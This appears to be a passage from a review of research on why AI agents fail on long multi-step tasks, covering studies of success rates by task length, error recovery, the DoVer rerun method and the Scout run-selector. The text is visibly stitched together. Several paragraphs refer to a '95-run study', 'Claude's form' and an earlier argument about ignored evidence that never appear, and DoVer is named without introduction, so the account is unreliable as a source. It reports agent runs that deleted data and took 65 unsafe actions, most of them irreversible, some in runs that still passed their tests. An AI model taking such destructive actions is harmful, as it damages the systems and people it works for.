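*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) studied more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers lengthened tasks by adding steps or combining several tasks, and measured the success rate at each length. It fell sharply in all four areas they tested: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest robot tasks and 7% of the longest. If each subtask had succeeded independently 93% of the time, the rate would have fallen that low only after about 34 subtasks, but the robot tasks had only a few. The added subtasks must have been harder, or they interfered with each other.

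The robot result, however, cannot be a case of ignored evidence, because the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out and never saw the result of any step. Long tasks can therefore fail even when the model has no evidence to use.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures into seven categories, including false assumptions and the accumulation of earlier errors. They checked its labels against human ones on 40 runs, which the 95-run study did not do. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 between two human annotators and 0.84 between the model and one human. This agreement is reassuring about the categories, but the study doesn't record whether anything in the log contradicted the error. Its proposed remedies, such as checking plans while the agent carries them out and improving memory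 for early instructions, are also untested.

Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs, including successful ones, which let them measure how often agents recover from mistakes. This can't be measured from failed runs alone. Two annotators agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and where the first one was (0.73). After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

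Programming agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task in 72%, because a failing test or error message often exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. This suggests that rechecking against the environment works better than relying on an agent's own reflection, although the two groups also faced different tasks. The preprint describes these comparisons as directional and still has placeholders for some of the recovery results.

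They also found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up from several weak decisions. Claude's form required one main origin per run, so it may have oversimplified some of the 95 failures.

### Interventions that researchers have tested

Ma and colleagues reran failed agents, using Magentic-One on the same hand-crafted Who&When tasks. For each attempt within a failed run, they used a language model to guess which step had gone wrong. They then restored the system to that step, edited the plan or an instruction, and let the agents continue. This removes the later history and changes the faulty plan, whereas ordinary replanning leaves the history in place.

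On the Who&When tasks, 17.6% of these reruns succeeded. The rate was 27.5% on an easier set of questions and 49% on mathematics problems with a different team of agents. Two other methods, which added criticism only at the end of the run, rescued none of 26 failed cases. DoVer had about twelve tries per case, but that alone does not explain the difference, because at 17.6% per try, one try at each of the 26 cases would have rescued four or five on average. The timing of the correction therefore seems to matter. However, neither of the other methods restarted from the suspected step without an edit, so some of DoVer's successes may have come from trying again rather than from the edit.

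Many of the tests were also inconclusive (58 to 67% on the Who&When tasks), often because the agents could not carry out the corrected instruction. In one case the edit told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool to do so. After the researchers added that tool and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

Rahman and colleagues instead trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in logs. They gave it several finished runs of the same task and kept the run it rated most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this raised success from 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%, or about seven more tasks. When the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the runs, the success rate was 84.3%. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the runs Scout chose scored 78.0%,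 compared with 75.6% for a single Opus run. But a single run by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8%, so the gain over the best single agent was only 1.2 points.

Scout chose between complete runs and repaired none of them. That works in a sandbox, where the rejected runs can be deleted. In a real company, each rejected run might already have renamed an account or sent a message. Even the chosen run may have done damage, since some runs that passed their tests had also deleted data. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in their logs, three quarters of them irreversible.

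Wang and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could stop an agent at its first mistake, but they did not test this. They also cite experiments by Xiao and others in which the same intervention rescued some runs but disrupted others. Success in those experiments improved when a separate program decided whether to intervene.
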